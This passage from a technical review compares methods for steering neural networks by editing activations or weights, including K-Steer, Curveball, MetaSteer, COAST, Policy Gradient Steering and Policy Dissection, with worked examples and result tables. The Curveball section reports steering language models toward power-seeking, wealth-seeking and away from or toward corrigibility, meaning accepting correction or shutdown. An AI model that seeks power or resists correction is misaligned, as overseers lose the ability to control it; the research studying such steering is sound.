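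In the passage example, the agent turns right when h lies between 1.5 and 4.5. Suppose a classifier for "beside the opening" has the logit −|h − 3|, which two ReLU units can compute. Its gradient pushes h towards 3 from either side. With α = 2, the edit moves h from 0 to 2 and from 5 to 3, so the agent turns right in both cases. No constant added to h would put both values in the right-turn range. From h = 0, a single step with α = 5 would overshoot to 5, while repeated steps with α = 1 would stop at 3.

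Because the gradient comes from the classifier rather than the policy, the edit can change the classifier's output without changing the agent's behaviour, as with a linear probe.

Oozeer and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B toward one, two or three tones or debating styles at once. The main baseline was a difference vector, or the average of several when there was more than one target. They set each method's strength to the highest value at which another language model still rated the text as coherent. They scored each method by how much it raised the targets' probability according to a separate classifier applied to the model's final-layer activations.

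K-Steer scored higher than the difference vectors in 14 of 15 comparisons. With one target, K-Steer raised the probability by 0.17 to 0.56, and the vectors raised it by 0.02 to 0.43. With three targets, neither effect exceeded 0.09. K-Steer did not change the accuracy of the two tested models on 171 general-knowledge questions, while the vectors lowered it by up to 4.5 percentage points.

The scoring probably favours K-Steer, because the classifier that gives the score has the same architecture as the one whose gradient K-Steer follows. Oozeer and colleagues also had a language model judge the text for the label combinations on which the classifier's scores differed most. The judge chose K-Steer in 10 of 15 cases. When the researchers edited all layers at once, neither method was clearly better.

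There is also little evidence that the curved path matters. Repeated steps helped when α was small, but on six pairs of debating styles their best scores averaged 0.73, compared with 0.75 for single steps. This comparison is rough because the two tests may have edited different layers. Any advantage K-Steer has seems to come from choosing a direction for each state.

### Curveball: moving along a curve

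Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, build the curve into the coordinates. They begin with activations from thousands of paired examples, with and without a behaviour. Kernel principal component analysis finds the principal components after adding products of activations as extra coordinates, so a straight line in the new space can be a curve in the original one. The polynomial kernel

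k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ, with p = 2 or 3

gives the inner product of two expanded points without computing all those products.

The method keeps about 20 components, written φ(h), and finds the unit vector ẑ that points from the average negative example to the average positive one. At run time it computes

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αẑ) + [h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))]

The term in brackets restores whatever the 20 components fail to reproduce.

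The return mapping φ⁻¹ is difficult because most points in the expanded space do not correspond to any activations. With one activation and p = 2, the coordinates are h and h², apart from constant factors. The state h = 2 becomes (2, 4), and adding (1, 4) gives (3, 8). No value of h produces this point, since 3² is 9, and the closest match is h ≈ 2.83. From h = 0, the same addition gives (1, 4), and the closest match is h ≈ 1.94. The same addition therefore moves h by about 0.83 from the first state and 1.94 from the second, so the edit depends on the state.

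In general, computing φ⁻¹ means finding the activations a that minimise ‖φ(a) − z‖² for a target point z, and there is usually no exact solution. Raval and colleagues approximate it with a regression from the new coordinates back to the training activations. For synthetic data, they instead average the training activations, giving more weight to those near the target. This average always stays within the range of the training data, which guards against off-distribution activations but also limits how far an edit can go.

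To test whether activation spaces are curved, the researchers define a distortion ratio

R = E[d_geo / d_Euc]

Here d_geo is the length of the geodesic, the shortest path along the surface on which the data lie, d_Euc is the straight-line distance, and E is an average over 500 random pairs. On a flat surface, R should be 1. For opposite points on a circle, it is π/2, or about 1.57.

Raval and colleagues learn the surface with autoencoders, which compress each activation vector into a short code and decode it again. Their ratio R is the path length divided by d_Euc. The path length uses the decoder's Jacobian to convert steps in the code into distances between activations, but d_Euc is the distance between the codes. A decoder that tripled every number would therefore give R = 3 without any curvature. The method also lengthens paths through areas where several autoencoders give different results.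 Many of the reported ratios are far above 1, but for these reasons they are weak evidence that activation spaces are curved.

A test on artificial data is more convincing because the researchers set the curvature. They placed two classes of points on patches of a sphere. On strongly curved spheres, Curveball's edits deviated from the surface about a third as far as linear edits did. At low curvature, the two methods performed similarly.

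The results in language models were mixed. The table shows, for Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, the largest increase in the probability of the answer matching each behaviour. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction or shutdown.

| Behaviour | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
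| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrigible | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |

Curveball did better in seven of these eight comparisons. In open-ended writing, where a language model scored the text for humour, rudeness, excitement or sadness, linear steering did better in four of eight comparisons, Curveball did better in three, and they tied in one. On Llama, linear steering raised the rudeness score by 85.7 points, while Curveball raised it by 26.1. Linear steering hardly affected Phi's multiple-choice answers but raised its writing scores by 61 to 90 points, so a poor choice of layer or strength may explain part of the gap in the table.

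Raval and colleagues also propose predicting where Curveball will help by correlating the size of its edit at each example with the distance from that example to its opposite. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, near zero for most of the writing traits, and −0.42 for corrigibility. The negative correlation is consistent with Curveball's loss on corrigibility in Llama, but corrigibility was its biggest success in Phi.

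### MetaSteer: changing how the network reads its context

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, edit weights instead of activations. In a transformer, attention lets the activations at one word draw on those at other words. The network computes a query for one word and a key for another, and their inner product sets how much the first word draws on the second. MetaSteer replaces each of the four weight matrices involved in attention with

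W̃ = W + λABᵀ

where A and B are narrow matrices, so the change has few parameters, and λ sets its size. The training data are pairs of better and worse responses to an instruction, for many different concepts. Training adjusts A and B until the better responses become more probable than they were in the original model. After that the weights stay fixed, and the same A and B serve concepts that were not in the training data.

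A fixed change to the weights can have a different effect in every context. For example, if the query and the key are each one activation times a weight of 1, and the score is their product, then raising the query's weight to 1.5 adds 2 to the score when both activations are 2, and nothing when either is 0. The softmax that follows makes the effect on later activations non-linear as well. In practice, MetaSteer is a form of light fine-tuning. It needs attention layers, which the convolutional maze policy and the recurrent Sokoban agents do not have.

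Jafari and colleagues tested MetaSteer on six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. On AxBench, which scores steering toward a concept from 0 to 2, MetaSteer scored 1.51 to 1.62, compared with 0.97 to 1.53 for prompting. On CLaS-Bench, which tests answering in a chosen language, it led on all six models by 0.7 to 9.9 points out of 100. On a personality benchmark, it led on three of the six, and all the differences were tiny.

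The baseline in each case was the benchmark's best reported method, not a difference vector, so these results do not show that a context-dependent edit beats a fixed one. Jafari and colleagues did compare MetaSteer's average shift in the activations with the difference vector for the same concept, and found that agreement varied between concepts.

### COAST: a gate built from successes and failures

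COAST needs a mixture of successful and failed attempts at a task. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, ran each robot policy 15 times per task, recorded the activations at one layer, and computed the covariance matrix R of each group. They turned each R into a matrix called a conceptor:

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

Here a is a setting called the aperture. The conceptor multiplies a direction with variance λ by λ/(λ + a⁻²), which is close to 1 where the activations vary a lot and close to 0 where they hardly vary. Let C₊ come from the successes and C₋ from the failures. The combined matrix

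C_steer = (C₊⁻¹ + (I − C₋)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

keeps directions that vary in successful runs but not in failed ones. At run time the activations become

h ← [(1 − β)I + βC_steer]h

with a strength β between 0 and 1. If a direction has a value of 0.9 in C₊ and 0.1 in C₋, its combined value is 0.82. If it has 0.9 in both, the combined value is 0.10. With β = 0.3, the edit multiplies the first direction by about 0.95 and the second by 0.73.

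COAST changes the activations by β(C_steer − I)h. The change depends on the current state, but doubling h doubles it, so the edit is linear. Unlike a fixed vector, a linear edit can make the quarter turn on the circle from every starting point, using one fixed matrix that sends (x, y) to (−y, x). A non-linear encoding therefore does not always require a non-linear edit. COAST's matrix can only weaken directions by different amounts, so it cannot make that turn or add a signal where there is none.

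The table shows average success rates for the version of COAST that applies the same matrix throughout, with a difference vector as the linear baseline.

| Policy | Benchmark | Unedited | Difference vector | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | MetaWorld | 69% | 79% | 94% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | 43% | 47% | 76% |
| π0.5 | RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 55% |
| π0-FAST | MetaWorld | 71% | 71% | 82% |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-10 | 62% | 71% | 84% |
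| GR00T N1.5 | RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy | RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 45% |

The first three policies take images and a verbal instruction, and all three benchmarks simulate a robot handling objects. Testing used 30 new runs per task, with arrangements not included in the fitting. COAST also raised π0.5's success rate on a real robot by an average of 40 percentage points across three tasks, with 15 trials each.

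This is the strongest evidence for any of the four methods, but the advantage over a difference vector does not come from non-linearity. According to Miao and colleagues, the directions that separate success from failure span about 1% of the 1,024 dimensions in π0.5, or around ten, so a single vector captures only part of the difference. The policies also had room to improve. For MetaWorld and LIBERO-10, the researchers used partly trained versions because the fully trained ones rarely fail.

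COAST tended to help more on tasks where C₊ and C₋ were more similar, with a rank correlation of 0.59. This result and Braun's finding that vectors work best when the two groups are well separated can both be true, because Miao and colleagues subtract each group's average before computing its covariance. Their measure therefore compares the shapes of the two clouds of activations and ignores the distance between them.

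### What a successful flexible edit proves

An edit can control behaviour using information that the policy itself does not use. In the corridor policy, suppose an edit reads the coin's colour from a third unit, which affects no action, and sets the other two units to (2, 0) for a gold coin and (0, 2) for a silver one. The agent now usually goes right for gold and left for silver. Colour played no part in the original policy, so the link between colour and direction comes entirely from the edit.

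Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this objection. They study causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. The experimenter uses a reversible map to give the hidden state new coordinates, then replaces the coordinates thought to hold one of the algorithm's variables with those from another input. The experimenter then reverses the map and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's. The rotation that Csordás and colleagues learned for their recurrent networks is a linear example of such a map.

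The proof shows that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm matches every network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that, at every layer, each possible output has a hidden state that leads to it. Roughly, the map can then work as a lookup table, sending each swapped state to one that gives the right answer.

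Training can find such maps in practice, even for networks that have learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a sentence mentions two people and the model must name the one who receives something. Language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm perfectly when the maps were non-linear. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, while a linear map improved only as the model learned the task.

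One response is to test the maps on harder held-out data. The maps passed an ordinary test on new sentences but failed when the sentences contained only names absent from training. For a policy, a comparable test would use new layouts or goal positions instead of more states from familiar levels. Running the same edit on an untrained copy of the policy would be another useful control.

The other reply is to restrict the map to linear functions. This seemed to sacrifice little when *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. But the restriction is not a complete safeguard. Linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model solved the task, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that linear maps can also learn part of the algorithm. *Parasite Features* (2026)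 shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into a pathway that imitates the variable under study. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More expressive maps make such false pathways more likely.

How far the objection applies also depends on what the edit was fitted to do. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the network give particular outputs. K-Steer, Curveball and COAST fit their directions to recorded activations and use the network's behaviour mainly to choose settings such as the layer and the strength, which leaves much less room for the fitting to create a new route to the desired output. MetaSteer trains directly on the desired responses, so the objection applies to it more strongly. Its success on unfamiliar concepts is good evidence that it can control a model, but weaker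 evidence about what the model represented before the edit.

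## Learning the edit from the policy's own gradients

Fitting an edit to recorded activations does not show how the policy's actions will respond to it. An experimenter can instead compute how the probability of each action changes with the activations, then move the activations in the direction that makes rewarded actions more likely. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) used this approach to find a single fixed vector. In a small gridworld, the vector worked where difference vectors, COAST and K-Steer had almost no effect. Because adding this vector is a linear edit and K-Steer is non-linear, the result bears directly on whether the failure of linear steering indicates non-linearity.

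Researchers have already optimised vectors in language models for their effect on behaviour. *Steering Geometry* (2026) treats such vectors as a separate family from those built from activation differences, and lists several earlier examples. Poupart and colleagues applied the idea to agents, using rewards as the training signal.

### Two routes to the same goal

The gridworld has eight squares. The agent starts on the left and has to reach a goal on the right through either three squares above or three below. Both routes take at least four moves. Training rewarded the agent only for reaching the goal, and the trained agent takes the upper route 43% of the time. Poupart and colleagues then froze the policy and tried to make it prefer one route. The parameter counts they report match a network with one input per square, two hidden layers of 16 units and four outputs.

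The researchers ran the frozen policy and sorted the successful runs by route. The difference vector was the average activation over all steps of the upper-route runs minus the average over all steps of the lower-route runs. They built COAST's matrix from the same two sets of runs and trained K-Steer's classifier to tell the two sets apart. They chose each method's strength using validation runs. The table shows how often the agent took the requested route in new runs, with standard deviations.

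| Method | Upper route, when requested | Lower route, when requested |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.43 (± 0.06) | 0.57 (± 0.06) |
| Random vector | 0.45 (± 0.06) | 0.57 (± 0.08) |
| Difference vector | 0.41 (± 0.07) | 0.52 (± 0.08) |
| COAST | 0.49 (± 0.02) | 0.51 (± 0.02) |
| K-Steer | 0.45 (± 0.06) | 0.56 (± 0.06) |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.82 (± 0.07) | 0.83 (± 0.07) |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 (± 0.13) | 0.92 (± 0.05) |

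None of the three existing methods clearly beat a random vector. COAST produced a nearly even split between routes whichever one the researchers requested, perhaps because its matrix mostly weakens activations and so reduces any preference the agent had.

Policy Gradient Steering also needed little data. With one demonstration of each route, it reached 0.82 for the upper route and 0.83 for the lower, while the three existing methods stayed between 0.40 and 0.49 for the upper route.

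### Why the difference is zero where the agent chooses

The agent chooses its route on the start square. In a feed-forward policy, the activations depend only on the current observation, so a run that is about to go up and a run that is about to go down have the same activations h there. The difference between them is

h − h = 0

The activations differ only after the agent has moved, when they reflect which squares it has reached. Averaging over whole runs gives a vector that is not zero, but the start square cancels out of it. For one shortest run on each route, the vector is

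v = ¼[(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) − (l₁ + l₂ + l₃)]

where u₁ to u₃ are the activations on the three upper squares and l₁ to l₃ those on the three lower ones. It represents being on the upper route rather than choosing it.

The difference vector, v, may point the wrong way. Poupart and colleagues applied it to the last hidden layer. Only a linear layer follows, so adding v once changes the log-odds of "up" against "down" by the average log-odds on the upper route minus the average on the lower route. An agent on the upper route finishes by going down to the goal, while an agent on the lower route finishes by going up. The published action probabilities for each square imply that adding v once would lower the log-odds of "up" by about 1. This estimate is rough because the probabilities are rounded averages, but rounding does not change its sign. The measured changes, to 0.41 and 0.52, are also in the wrong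 direction, though smaller than the spread. If the estimate is right, subtracting v would have sent the agent up, but the preprint does not report that test.

K-Steer has a similar problem. Its classifier is trained with the start square under both labels, so it can't learn from that square which action leads where. Its gradient there comes from what distinguishes the later squares.

The argument applies to runs sorted by outcome, not to every difference vector. Mini and colleagues compared two mazes, one with cheese and one without, so the observations already differed. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the usual method for language models, which likewise subtracts activations from two different prompts. In the robot tests of COAST, the starting scene varied from run to run, so activations from successful and failed runs could differ before the robot did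 anything. The gridworld agent sees only its own position, so its activations before the choice are the same whatever the outcome.

A recurrent policy may also avoid the problem, but only if something before the junction influences the choice, because its hidden state can then already contain a plan when it reaches the junction, as in the Sokoban agents. In this gridworld the choice comes on the first move, so a recurrent network that always starts from the same state would also have identical activations in both runs. The activations would also be identical at a later junction if the runs had the same history and only the random draw of an action separated them.

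### From returns to a vector

Policy Gradient Steering uses the same gradient as REINFORCE but takes it with respect to the activations instead of the weights:

v = E[ρₜ (Gₜ − b(oₜ)) ∇ₕ log π(aₜ | oₜ)]

Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability of the agent's action at step t, given its observation oₜ. The gradient ∇ₕ log π is the direction in activation space that raises this probability fastest. Gₜ is the return from that step onward under the new reward, which in the gridworld is +1 for a successful upper run and −1 for a successful lower one. Subtracting a typical return, b(oₜ), reduces noise. If the runs come from another policy, ρₜ corrects for how likely the frozen policy was to take the same action; otherwise it equals 1. The experimenter stores the average over all steps as one vector and adds it in every state.

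With one run of each kind, the start square contributes

∇ₕ log π(up) − ∇ₕ log π(down) = ∇ₕ(z_up − z_down)

where z is a logit. The softmax's normalising term is the same for both actions and cancels. At the last hidden layer, the right-hand side is w_up − w_down, the difference between the output weights of the two actions. The activations on the start square are identical in the two runs, but the actions are not, and the method uses the actions.

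The other squares contribute much less than the start square, where the agent is undecided. For a linear output layer, the gradient for an action is its own weight vector minus the policy's average weight vector. This difference is close to zero when the policy is almost certain of that action. With the published probabilities and the same return at every step, the sum over both runs is about 0.76w_up − 0.86w_down + 0.11w_right.

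The test was favourable in this respect, because a policy that took the lower route 99.9% of the time would probably produce no upper-route runs to reward. Demonstrations from another agent could supply such runs, but ρₜ would then give the rare action very little weight.

Because the vector is fixed, it also acts in states where the agent has no choice to make. On the start square, the average probability of going up rose from 0.42 to 0.73. On the top-right square, where the agent has to go down, it rose from 0.05 to 0.19, even though going up there only pushes the agent into the edge of the grid. This helps explain why the average path grew from 4.36 to 4.54 moves. The log-odds of "up" against "down" increased by about 1.6 in both squares, so the vector had nearly the same effect in two quite different states, even though part of the edit passed through a layer of ReLUs.

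### Setting the strength by action KL

Strengths are hard to compare between methods, since α = 1 means something different for each. Poupart and colleagues therefore also set the strength by action KL. For the original policy π and the edited policy π′, it is

KL = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π′(a)]

summed over actions and averaged over states. It is zero when the policies are identical and can never be negative, so its slope at α = 0 is zero and the first term that matters is quadratic:

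KL ≈ ½α² vᵀFv, with F = E[∇ₕ log π(a | o) ∇ₕ log π(a | o)ᵀ]

F is the Fisher matrix. The number vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities of sampled actions change as the activations move along v. Setting the KL equal to a chosen budget ε gives

α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

Suppose the corridor policy gives left and right equal probability, and the experimenter adds the vector (2, −2), which raises the logit gap by 4 per unit of α. With two actions, vᵀFv is p(1 − p) times the square of that rate, where p is the probability of "right", so here it is 0.25 × 16 = 4. A KL budget of 0.1 gives α ≈ 0.22, which raises the probability of "right" from 50% to 71%, with an exact KL of 0.097. If the probability of "right" starts at 12%, the formula gives α ≈ 0.35 and a final probability of 35%, but the exact KL is 0.14. The approximation is local, and it is less accurate when the policy starts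 with a high probability on one action. If v hardly affects the actions, vᵀFv is near zero and α becomes very large.

A budget also allows a fairer comparison with methods that change more of the network. Fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix, as MetaSteer does. ReFT keeps the weights fixed and learns a change to the activations that depends on their current values. Poupart and colleagues trained all of them on the new reward and scaled each to a budget of 0.1.

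| Method | Numbers learned | Upper route | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Gradient Steering | 32 | 0.80 (± 0.04) | 0.097 (± 0.004) |
| ReFT | 66 | 0.77 (± 0.07) | 0.097 (± 0.006) |
| LoRA | 76 | 0.75 (± 0.07) | 0.138 (± 0.097) |
| Fine-tuning | 484 | 0.83 (± 0.03) | 0.091 (± 0.002) |

One LoRA fit had almost no curvature, which explains the large spread in LoRA's KL. The differences in route choice are small compared with their spread. Although ReFT can respond to the current state, it did no better than the fixed vector, so the training signal seems to have mattered more here than the form of the edit.

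### Chess puzzles

Poupart and colleagues next used Maia, a family of chess networks. According to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), Maia's design is based on AlphaZero's, but it learns to predict a human player's next move instead of the best move. It therefore learns by imitation rather than from reward.

The researchers fitted separate edits for three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles for each and rewarding the puzzle's solution. On new puzzles, a single fixed edit raised the log-probability of the solution by 0.403 (± 0.005) on average, equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 1.5. LoRA, ReFT and fine-tuning raised the log-probability by 0.378 to 0.382. Adding all three edits at once raised it by 0.804 (± 0.014), about as much as LoRA and fine-tuning. The ranking of the methods changed on Maia networks trained to imitate weaker or stronger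 players.

Poupart and colleagues interpret the combined gain as compatible objectives adding up. The action KL suggests that the three edits also overlap heavily. Under the quadratic approximation, three edits with a KL of 0.1 each would have a combined KL of 0.3 if they were unrelated and 0.9 if they were identical. The measured KL was 0.69. Perhaps all three mostly make the network favour the solution of any tactical puzzle. Scaling up a single edit to the same KL would test this, but the preprint does not include that control.

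The choice of layer had a large effect. On their own, edits to the first of the six residual blocks gained 0.417, edits to the last gained 0.152, and edits to the final move-scoring part gained 0.093, but the move-scoring edits made the solutions less likely when combined. Linear steering is supposed to be most predictable near the output, which seems to conflict with this result, but that predictability is not much use in chess. A vector added near the output tends to favour the same moves in every position, while the winning move differs from puzzle to puzzle. After an early edit, the later layers can turn the same vector into a different preference in each position, so a non-linear readout can make a fixed vector more effective as well as less.

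The successful chess edits used one number per channel, repeated on all 64 squares. An edit with a separate number per channel for each square gained only 0.208, despite having 64 times as many numbers to adjust, probably because 40 puzzles were too few to learn them. In Heist, the uniform offset also worked better than vectors tied to particular places.

### Football matches

The football results are much less consistent. Poupart and colleagues edited trained team policies in a simulated football game, with a KL budget of about 0.1. In one team that rarely passes, the vector raised completed passes per match from 6.0 (± 4.6) to 29.8 (± 16.0). LoRA reached 32.0 (± 17.7) and ReFT 16.0 (± 13.5), while fine-tuning and a random vector had no visible effect. With the vector, pass attempts rose from 12.8 to 64.0, so the share completed stayed at 47%. The average goal difference went from +0.2 to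 −0.4, but it varied too much between matches to show a real decline.

The passing vectors also increased passing against opponents not used for fitting. Other combinations of team and behaviour mostly failed. With vectors fitted to each team's own matches, the average moved in the intended direction in only 5 of 12 combinations of four teams and three behaviours (passes, regaining possession and shots). One team's completed passes fell from its usual 70 to 28 with a vector meant to increase passing. Vectors fitted to the matches of the team best at each behaviour worked about as often, in 4 of 9 cases.

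Assigning credit for an event is difficult when many players contribute to it. In another test on the team that rarely passes, the team completed 29.8 passes when the return weighted each step a quarter as much as the one before, 7.2 when it weighted all later steps equally, and 7.4 without an edit. Actions long before a pass probably add noise to the gradient. A linear edit can therefore be poor even when its vector comes from the policy's own gradients.

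### How much the gridworld comparison proves

In the gridworld, a fixed vector changed the route where K-Steer, a non-linear method, did not. An experimenter who had tried only difference vectors might have wrongly concluded that the policy's route preference was too non-linear for linear steering. The failure of one vector is evidence of a non-linear cause only if the experimenter has also searched for better vectors.

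In the main comparison, Policy Gradient Steering edited both hidden layers while the other steering methods edited only the second, but this advantage doesn't explain the gap between them. When Poupart and colleagues restricted their method to the second layer and used the best steering strength for that setting, the agent took the upper route with probability 0.81 (± 0.03), compared with 0.86 for both layers in the same set of tests.

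Other limitations are more serious. Poupart and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, after adapting them from language models and robots. The edit strengths selected for those methods were low, averaging 0.09 to 0.23, and the preprint does not report the effects of stronger edits. The researchers also gave the methods only route labels, copied to every step of a run, although they could have labelled the start square by action. Even with action labels, a K-Steer classifier would have received identical activations under both labels, so the real obstacle is that it does not use the policy's output layer. The failure is therefore evidence against choosing edits from these activations alone, not against non-linear edits in general.

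The policy is also tiny, and its output is an exactly linear function of the layer where the difference vector failed. This makes the failure unusually easy to diagnose, because the softmax is the only non-linearity in the readout that could have caused it. But a test on such a simple policy cannot show how often non-linearity makes steering fail in deeper ones. The chess and football tests used larger networks but did not include difference vectors, COAST or K-Steer.

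Even within the gridworld, the upper-route probability fluctuated, from 0.71 with 8 runs to 0.86 with 16 and 0.72 with 32. The preprint dates from July 2026, and no independent replication appears to exist.

### Evidence from other networks

The broader claim that the choice of vector can matter more than the form of the edit has independent support. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) took image generators that others had improved with reinforcement learning and tried to reproduce the improvement by adding the same vectors to the original generators for every prompt. The average activation differences between the improved and original generators, used as the vectors, recovered 12–79% of the gain in reward across six models. Vectors of the same form, but optimised to make the output match the improved generator's, recovered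 90–96%.

For rendering text in images, the averaged vectors recovered only 22%. The optimised vectors kept 96% of their gain after the component along the averaged vectors was removed, so the average difference pointed almost entirely in the wrong direction. For an objective based on human preferences, it pointed in roughly the right direction but was too short. Vectors trained directly from reward slightly exceeded the original gain on both objectives. *LinEAS* makes the related point that, in language models, fitting edits one layer at a time does not account for their effects on later layers.

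Meral and colleagues also traced how a constant vector can have a different effect for each prompt. The vectors shift the activations for the words of the prompt, and attention then carries this shift into the image activations. When they replaced what attention passed from the words to the image with the unedited version, only 20.5% of the text-rendering gain remained. As in chess, the later layers make the effect of a fixed edit depend on the input.

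Robot policies provide evidence closer to reinforcement learning agents. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares policies before and after training with PPO. These policies build each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. A small part of the network produces vectors that shift and scale the activations. Its only input is the stage of the denoising process, so the vectors do not depend on the camera image, the instruction or the robot's progress. In π0.5, keeping only PPO's changes to this part preserved at least 84% of the improvement on each of four benchmarks. On ManiSkill, the success rate was 42.2% before training, 89.1% after it and 87.5% with only these changes. In GR00T N1.5, the same test preserved only about 19% of the improvement. Much of π0.5's improvement therefore came from changes to vectors that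 do not depend on what the robot sees, although this is not purely additive steering because the vectors also scale the activations.

Fixed vectors have limits even when trained well. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer in four frozen language models on mathematics problems. The models' accuracy ranged from 6.9 percentage points below full training to 7.9 above it. LoRA, whose effect can vary with the input, beat the vectors in 13 of 16 comparisons, usually by a few points. Meral and colleagues found a similar gap when an image generator had to learn something new, in this case the likenesses of six fictional people. Fixed vectors recovered 68–83% of the likeness that ordinary training achieved, and a LoRA edit with the same number of parameters recovered more.

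## Edits that are adjusted at every step of an episode

Each action changes the next observation, which changes the activations that the next edit acts on. A vector that works for one decision can overshoot or lose its effect over an episode. In the corridor, a constant edit left the agent hovering about four squares from the coin, and the Sokoban agent replanned as soon as an edit stopped. Several methods therefore adjust the edit while the agent acts.

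### A constant push and a corrected one

Suppose a robot arm normally moves at a height of 10 cm, and an experimenter wants 20 cm. Whenever the arm is away from 10 cm, the policy closes a share r of the gap at each step. An edit of strength α raises the arm by a further α cm, so the height x follows

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + r(10 − xₜ) + αₜ

With r = 0.5 and a constant α of 5, the arm rises from 10 cm to 15, 17.5 and 18.75 cm, then settles at 20 cm. But this α is right for only one value of r. If the policy resists less in another part of the task and r falls to 0.25, the arm settles at 30 cm. If r rises to 1, it settles at 15 cm.

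A feedback controller instead computes α from the current error, eₜ = 20 − xₜ. The table shows where the arm settles.

| r | Constant α = 5 | α = 0.5 × error | α = 0.5 × error + 0.1 × sum of errors so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30 cm | 16.7 cm | 20 cm |
| 0.5 | 20 cm | 15 cm | 20 cm |
| 1 | 15 cm | 13.3 cm | 20 cm |

If the push is proportional to the error, the result depends less on r, but the arm always stops short of the target because the push shrinks as the arm approaches. Adding the sum of past errors to the push removes this shortfall, since the sum keeps growing until the error is gone. The correction can be slow, as with r = 0.5, where the arm reaches 16 cm after one step and then closes only a tenth of the remaining gap per step.

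This kind of controller works without an estimate of how strongly the policy responds to an edit, so it can handle some of the non-linearity that makes a fixed strength fail, but it must adjust the edit in the right direction. In the passage example, the score for "right" rises with h up to 3 and then falls. Beyond that point, a controller that raises h when the score is too low would lower the score further, and the growing error would cause it to raise h by larger amounts.

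### Activating units on command

An early example in reinforcement learning is Policy Dissection, which Li, Peng and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*. They used agents trained with PPO or SAC on tasks such as driving and walking, and looked for single units that control attributes of movement such as speed or yaw (the direction the body faces).

They ran each policy for five episodes and recorded every unit's output alongside the movement attributes. A Fourier transform over short, overlapping windows showed which frequencies were strong in each recording and when. For each attribute, they chose the unit whose frequency pattern was closest to the attribute's.

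Matching frequencies do not reveal whether raising the unit's output raises or lowers the attribute. For that, Li and colleagues measured the average phase difference p between the two signals and computed

v = cρ, with ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π

ρ is 1 if the signals rise and fall together and −1 if they move in opposition. To trigger a behaviour, the researchers replace the unit's output with v. They set the scale c by trial and error or with an automatic controller. Some behaviours need several units. Cassie, a two-legged robot trained only to move forward, did a backflip when the researchers activated its units for height, pitch and knee force.

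In most of the tests, a person supplied the feedback by pressing keys. The driving agents trained on 50 maps with about two other cars each, and the test used 20 new maps with about six cars each and scattered obstacles. Every collision added 1 to the cost.

| Driver | Steps with human input | Cost per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent alone | 0 | 3.37 | 75% |
| PPO agent, person activates units | 2.55 | 0.05 | 95% |
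| PPO agent, person sometimes takes the wheel | 30.58 | 0.32 | 92% |
| SAC agent alone | 0 | 5.75 | 75% |
| SAC agent, person activates units | 2.85 | 0.80 | 95% |
| Person alone | 405.57 | 0.47 | 95% |

A few key presses could replace much longer periods of manual driving, so the units clearly affect how the car moves. But the person decided when to activate them, so the success rates do not measure how well the edits would work without human supervision. The comparison also lacks a control in which the person activates randomly chosen units.

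A four-legged robot that could not sense its surroundings travelled 2.6 times as far through a field of obstacles when a person activated its units. With this help, it travelled 91% as far as a robot trained to avoid obstacles using vision.

In one test, a controller replaced the person, measuring the heading error of another four-legged robot, ANYmal, and setting its yaw unit accordingly. Li and colleagues found this about as precise as sending turning commands through the policy's normal input. The policy had been trained to follow such commands, so it probably needed some internal signal for yaw anyway. All these policies receive lists of measurements and produce continuous actions. The researchers left image-based policies and discrete actions to future work.

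### Fixed neuron values in robot models

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) edited OpenVLA and π0-FAST. Both are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are robot policies that act on images and instructions. They start from a model pretrained on images and text, then learn to imitate recorded robot movements.

The edit acts on the feed-forward layers of the transformer, each of which outputs

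Σ mᵢwᵢ

where mᵢ is the activation of neuron i, which depends on the input, and wᵢ is a fixed vector of weights. Passing wᵢ through the model's output layer gives a score for every word in its vocabulary, so an experimenter can see which words each neuron promotes. Häon and colleagues picked neurons that promote words related to "fast", "slow" or "up" and set their activations to a constant α. This changes the layer's output by Σ(α − mᵢ)wᵢ. The size of the change depends on the current activations, as it does in COAST, but not on any measurement of what the robot is doing.

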